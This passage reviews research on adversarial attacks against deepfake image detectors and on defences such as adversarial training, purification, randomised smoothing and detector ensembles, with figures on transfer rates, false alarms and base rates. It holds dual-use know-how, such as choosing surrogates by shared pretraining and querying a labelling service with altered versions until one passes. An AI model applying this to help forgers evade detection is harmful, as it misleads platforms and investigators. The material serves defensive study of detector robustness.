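Recent work has looked for attacks that transfer more reliably between detector families. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) reports on AADD-2025, a competition in which thirteen teams tried to fool several detectors, some of them undisclosed, while keeping the images close to the originals. The top teams' images scored between 0.74 and 0.93 on structural similarity. The organisers concluded that combining surrogate detectors improved transfer and that altering a generator's latent code worked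 better than editing pixels.

In *ARMOR++*, Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose, adjust and mix five kinds of attack on images from that competition. Their three surrogates were convolutional networks, and the two target detectors were transformers. The targets misclassified 44.3% and 40.8% of the attacked low-quality images, and 32.1% and 28.7% of the high-quality ones. The best conventional attack succeeded on 19.6% and 18.3% of the low-quality images, and 14.9% and 13.1% of the high-quality ones. Success on the surrogates was close to 100%, so even the language model's attacks were less than half as successful against a different type of network.

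### What makes a good surrogate

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, examined which similarities between detectors help attacks transfer. They trained 60 face-deepfake detectors, one for every combination of six backbones (network designs), two kinds of pretraining (classifying everyday images or recognising faces) and five sets of training fakes. Using each detector in turn, they attacked 2,000 fakes with a budget of 8/255 and tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors. They measured success as the share of fakes that the target labelled correctly before the attack and labelled real after it.

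AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and CW-EOT, which uses expectation over transformation and pushes the score past the threshold by a margin, both succeeded on more than 99% of fakes when the attacker had the target detector's weights. When the attacker used one other detector as a surrogate, the average success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT.

These averages include both good and bad surrogates. To find out what makes a surrogate good, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared a characteristic with pairs that did not, holding the other relevant characteristics fixed. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, for pairs that shared each characteristic.

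| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training fakes | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The effect of pretraining matters because many developers start from the same few public models. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a detector keeps sensitivities from its pretraining even after further training, though they did not check this by examining the networks' internals. An attacker who correctly guesses the public model would have a better surrogate than most, even without knowing what data the defender added.

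The researchers then checked how often at least one of the other 59 detectors, used as a surrogate, yielded a version of a fake that fooled the target. With AutoAttack, this happened for 91.9% of fakes on average, compared with 7.21% for a single surrogate.

Much of that jump comes from the number of tries. If 59 attempts each had an independent 7.21% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be

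1 − (1 − 0.0721)^59 = 98.8%

The measured figure is lower because the attempts are not independent. For some fakes and some targets, attacks made with most of the surrogates fail. These failures overlap more for CW-EOT. If its attempts were independent, each with a 19.52% success rate, at least one would almost always succeed, but the measured rate was 90.0%.

In a stricter test, Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or had trained on all of the target's fakes. This left 30 or 40 surrogates for each target. Attacks built on at least one of them fooled the target on 29.71% of fakes with AutoAttack, 62.59% with CW-EOT and 64.48% when success with either attack counted. The remaining surrogates could still share the target's pretraining, the factor that helped CW-EOT most.

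Many of the detectors were also fairly weak. Their AUC averaged 0.75 on a mixture of all the manipulation types, and a small change can push a fake that barely scores as fake over the threshold. Stronger detectors may or may not hold up better. Eddoubi and colleagues found that DDA, the most accurate of their five independent detectors on unaltered images, was one of the two whose performance fell most.

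The 64.48% success rate is an upper bound for an attacker who gets no feedback, because a fake counts as a success if any of its 60 to 80 altered versions fools the target. An attacker who can submit only one version cannot be sure which to choose. If the service returns a label for each upload, the attacker can submit the versions in turn until one passes. This takes at most 80 queries per image, compared with the 985 per frame that Hussain and colleagues needed, and works even if the service hides its scores.

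## How well detectors can be defended, and what that means for their use

The most direct way to harden a detector is adversarial training. The defender attacks the detector, gives the altered images their correct labels and adds them to the training set. In its full form, the method looks for weights that

minimise the average over images of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)]

where y is the correct label, L measures the error in the detector's score, and δ can be any perturbation within the budget. The inner maximum is an attack, and the defender has to recompute it as the weights change. A cheaper version computes the attacked images once and then trains on them like any others.

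### Training on attacked images

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas tested the version that needs less computation in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, using XceptionNet and four newer detectors of face deepfakes. They trained the detectors on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated faces, with 80% ordinary images and 20% attacked ones. The attacks, each with a perturbation budget of 9/255, were PGD, FGSM (a single-step relative of PGD), and FPBA, which targets deepfake detectors and also disturbs an image's frequencies. The eleven training strategies differed in which attacks they used and in whether the attacked images were made using the detector's own design or several designs.

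The researchers then tested the detectors on other FaceForensics++ images and on Celeb-DF, a dataset made with a different face-swapping method. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the three attacks and five detectors. "Same design" means the attacker's surrogate had the same architecture as the target detector.

| Attacked images used in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, other design | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, other design |
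|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, own design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal on FaceForensics++ but hardly at all on Celeb-DF, where most strategies made the detectors slightly worse. The attacker's surrogate models were always trained on FaceForensics++, so the Celeb-DF results reflect unfamiliar fakes rather than a less informed attacker. Serrano and colleagues also report a "mitigation rate" for each strategy, but it can't be derived from the average success rates. One entry shows a 14.4% improvement where the average success rate rose from 53.0% to 55.7%.

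Some of the errors on Celeb-DF would probably have occurred without any attack. The definition of success does not exclude such errors, and the average AUC on unaltered Celeb-DF images was only 0.80 before hardening. If the scores of real and fake images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would misclassify about 28% of a balanced set even at the best threshold. On that estimate, such errors make up around half of the "successful" attacks on Celeb-DF.

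Hardening cost little on unaltered images. AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 on FaceForensics++ and rose slightly on Celeb-DF, to between 0.82 and 0.83.

The detectors seem to have learned something narrow. After training on PGD images computed on their own design, they misclassified at most 0.3% of PGD images, far less than the share of unaltered images that a detector with an AUC of 0.95 normally misclassifies. They still misclassified 7% to 43% of FGSM images, depending on the design. Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models learn the artifacts a particular attack leaves. When they trained on two of the attacks and tested on the third, the third attack succeeded 30% to 40% of the time on FaceForensics++. On Celeb-DF it succeeded 56% to 73% of the time, more often than against the unhardened detectors in every comparison.

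The experiment also favors the hardened detectors because it tests them only on images attacked using the original, unhardened ones. The 1.1% therefore measures how well a hardened detector resists old attacks, but a white-box attacker would compute new ones against it.

Other evidence suggests that adversarial training alone gives detectors little protection. Carlini and Farid (2020) expected this because it gives only limited robustness in ordinary image classification, which they consider an easier problem. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022), in *D4*, report that their experiments on diffusion-generated images confirmed this expectation. Jiang and colleagues found that adversarial training failed to protect reconstruction-based detectors.

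### Cleaning the image first

A defender can also leave the detector alone and process each image before scoring it, in the hope of removing the perturbation. If T is the processing step, such as blurring or JPEG compression, the detector scores T(x) instead of x. An attacker who knows about T simply includes it in the calculation:

minimise f(T(x + δ)), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

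JPEG compression involves rounding, which gives no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation. Kim, Kim and Woo did this in their entry to ImageCLEF 2026, a public competition in making and detecting deepfakes (*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, 2026).

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much an attacker's knowledge of the defense can matter, though for images given to AI agents rather than for deepfake detection. With JPEG compression as the cleaning step, accuracy was 40% under an attack that ignored the compression and 8.3% under one that accounted for it. With random noise instead, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

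Diffusion purification cleans an image by adding noise and having a diffusion model remove it along with the adversarial perturbation. Jiang and colleagues report that this did not stop their attacks. It can also remove the traces that a deepfake detector needs, because it redraws the picture with a generative model. In *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) treat much the same operation as an attack, in which a forger passes a fake through an image generator again to overwrite its traces. Hooda and colleagues cite cleaning methods that take up to 30 minutes per image.

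Kim and colleagues used cleaning as an alarm instead. They applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and measured how far the detector's raw score moved:

|f(T(x)) − f(x)|

An adversarial perturbation depends on a precise pattern of pixels, so smoothing an attacked image should change its detector score more than smoothing an ordinary one would. With EFFORT, a detector built on CLIP, the size of this change separated attacked from unattacked images with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the image source. It was less reliable with five other CLIP-based detectors. JPEG compression at quality 80 lowered the AUC for EFFORT to between 0.58 and 0.79, and at quality 70 or below the signal was useless. Many images shared online have lost at least that much detail.

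Two earlier versions of the alarm did well in small trials but poorly when Kim and colleagues ran them on the competition's 24,404 test images. One compared how cropping affected eight detectors. It reached an AUC of 0.98 in a small trial, but on the full set it gave false alarms on 87.2% of the most heavily compressed images and 6.7% of the least compressed. The other measured how unusual an image's internal features were. It made no errors in a trial with 100 images of each kind, but then caught none of the team's own 1,002 attacked images. The median-filter version did better, but the researchers did not test it against an attack designed to keep the score steady under filtering. They acknowledge that such an attack could plausibly fool both EFFORT and the alarm.

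Cropping may be a more practical obstacle. Kim and colleagues found that their perturbations were much less effective against some detectors when the system cropped the face before scoring it. Within a budget of 2/255, they could not make the same image evade detection both whole and cropped, though a larger budget might make this possible.

### Guarantees through random noise

Randomised smoothing differs from the other defences because it comes with a proof. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each, and reports the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this label is certain to survive. For two labels, the limit is

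R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R limits the overall length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the defence.

Guaranteeing a deepfake detector's label against even a small change takes a lot of noise. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by a single step of 1/255 gives a perturbation of length √150,528 × 1/255, or about 1.52. If 99% of the noisy copies get the label "fake", Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so a guarantee against that change needs noise with a standard deviation σ of about 0.65, or two thirds of the full brightness range. That much noise would presumably hide the faint traces that low-level detectors use.

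Guarantees against smaller perturbations require less noise and could still be useful. In the Carlini and Farid attack that made the smallest changes, perturbations of length 0.1 left the detector catching only 0.1% of fakes. By the same calculation, a σ of about 0.04 would protect against perturbations of that length and force the attacker to make larger changes, as long as the detector still worked on the noisy copies. The defence also takes a lot of computing, because certifying a single result typically requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025).

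### Combining detectors

Using several detectors helps only if the same perturbation doesn't fool them all, and detectors trained on similar data often share weaknesses. Hooda and colleagues tried to reduce this overlap by splitting each image into frequencies, from broad shading to fine detail, and giving each model a different set. This was possible because traces of synthesis are spread widely across the frequencies. A simple classifier detected fakes well using only about 6% of the frequencies. They also trained each model on attacked images.

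If a system labels an image fake whenever any of its n models does, an attacker has to fool all n at once. Hooda and colleagues proved that, for similar models and perturbations of a fixed length, this divides the number of independent directions in which an attack can succeed by about n. They count an altered image as adversarial if the detector misclassifies it and it stays close to the original. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 28% of the time against this defence and more than 90% of the time against others. Some of the attacks were adapted to the defence, which makes this a harder test than most. But none of the attackers had the models' weights, and the researchers left attacks that use them, known as white-box attacks, to future work.

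The detector in *Ghosts Beneath Textures* combines relations between textures with the content of the picture in a single system. It caught 88.1% of fakes under transfer attacks and 81.6% at the largest perturbation tested, 15.3 percentage points more than the best competing detector. Wang, Qin and colleagues did not use the target detector as a surrogate, and they explicitly excluded white-box attacks and attacks optimised against their detector.

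Requiring an attacker to fool every model increases false alarms, because any one model can then flag a real image. If two detectors each flag 5% of real images and their mistakes are independent, accepting a flag from either raises the rate to 9.75%. The rate was much higher for Kim and colleagues' system in the competition, which labelled an image fake if either of two detectors gave it a probability above 50%, or if both gave it more than 4%. The system caught 99.4% of the organisers' fakes and 88.2% of those made by participants, but it also flagged 57% of the real images in one set and 43% in another.

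They had chosen the 4% rule because it added 825 correct flags and only 392 false ones in a trial. But the trial had 5,000 fakes and 2,000 real images, so the rule caught an extra 16.5% of the fakes while flagging an extra 19.6% of the real images. It looked useful only because fakes outnumbered real images.

### Relying on detectors in practice

When fakes are a small minority of uploads, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even without an attack. Suppose 1% of a million uploaded images are fake. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images would flag 9,000 fakes and 49,500 real images, so only about 15% of its flags would be right.

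Lowering the threshold to catch more attacked fakes makes this worse. If the catch rate rises to 95% and the false alarm rate to 10%, the platform catches 500 more fakes and wrongly flags another 49,500 images, or 99 for each additional fake caught. Attackers could add to the problem by making real images look fake. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid, whose company GetReal sells detection software, says the hardest part of the job is keeping false alarms low. He compares a system with too many false alarms to car alarms, which people learn to ignore.

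These figures depend heavily on how common fakes are. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, from October 2026, Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If half of the platform's uploads were synthetic, about 95% of the original detector's flags would be correct. But Farid's estimate is for widely viewed content rather than all uploads, and "fake" covers more than generated images.

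Keeping the detector secret gives limited protection. Carlini and Farid argue that a defence is worth considering only if it works against an attacker who knows about it. Secrecy makes attacks less reliable, since a single surrogate often fails against an unfamiliar detector. But a forger can try several surrogates, or avoid perturbations. *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (2024) describes an attack that changes the content of a picture, such as the colour of the lips, using a generator adjusted to fool a surrogate. The attack weakened all eight detectors tested. Defences that remove or withstand small perturbations would not necessarily stop it.

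A forger who doesn't need a particular picture can also keep uploading new ones until one gets through. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and the attempts are independent, this takes ten uploads on average, though the chance of success within ten is only 65%. In practice, a detector may catch nearly everything from one generator and miss most images from another, so some forgers would need far more attempts and others far fewer. The calculation also ignores that a platform can block accounts after repeated flags.

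Timing also matters because, as Carlini and Farid point out, whoever moves second has the advantage. When a platform deploys a detector, forgers can study its behaviour and need to find only one method that works. When an organisation checks old news photographs, the fakes can no longer change, and investigators can use everything learned since. Serrano and colleagues' experiment is closer to checking old photographs, because the attacked images stayed fixed while the detectors improved. The attacks' low success rates on FaceForensics++ are therefore better evidence about later investigations than about screening uploads.

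However, a later investigation may not finish in time to prevent harm. According to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarises a New York Times profile, Farid remains confident in his analysis but says each investigation takes time. He puts the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds and says that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over."

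In the Scientific American interview, he is more hopeful about live video calls. A forger can spend all day on a file, but a fake on a call has to be produced in real time, while the detector can take five seconds and examine hundreds of frames. That makes it difficult to compute a new perturbation for each frame, but patterns computed in advance, like those Neekhara and colleagues added to every frame of a video, might still work.

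A fooled detector can do more harm than no detector because, as Carlini and Farid note, its verdict gives the fake extra credibility. Suppose an investigator thinks a disputed image is equally likely to be real or fake, and the detector again has a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate. A "real" verdict lowers the probability of a fake from 50% to about 10%. If the forger used an attack that cuts the catch rate to 10%, the probability after the same verdict should be about 49%, so the verdict is almost no evidence. The investigator usually can't tell whether the forger used such an attack.

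It is harder to establish how often forgers use such attacks. In Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), Farid says that deepfakes now evade tools he created, but the report attributes this to how good deepfakes have become, which does not require adversarial perturbations. Competitions are somewhat closer to real conditions than tests in which one team controls both the attack and the detector. In ImageCLEF 2026, Kim and colleagues altered their fakes by at most 2/255 to fool twelve detectors of their choosing. The fakes evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time and other participants' detectors 57.6% of the time. These rates include any fakes that the detectors would have missed without the alterations.

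Signed provenance and watermarks avoid some of these problems by marking files at creation. Signed provenance attaches information about a file's origin with a cryptographic signature, which reveals later changes, while a watermark puts a signal in the picture itself. A perturbation that fools a detector doesn't forge a signature. However, *The Concept of Post Fact Society*, a forum thread that reposts press coverage, describes companies that offer to remove watermarks and notes that editing or sharing a video can strip its metadata. A forger can also choose a generator that adds no mark. An unmarked image may therefore be a fake or an ordinary photograph, and people may still need a detector to tell which.

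Carlini and Farid nevertheless think detectors are worth having, because they make convincing fakes harder and slower to produce. Their example is Andrew Walz, a fictional candidate for the US Congress whom a 17-year-old invented during a school holiday. Walz had a website, a verified Twitter account, and a portrait downloaded from a site that generates faces. The detector of Wang, Zhang and colleagues would have flagged the unaltered portrait. A student who knew nothing about adversarial attacks would then have had to look for another picture that passed, and might have found one.
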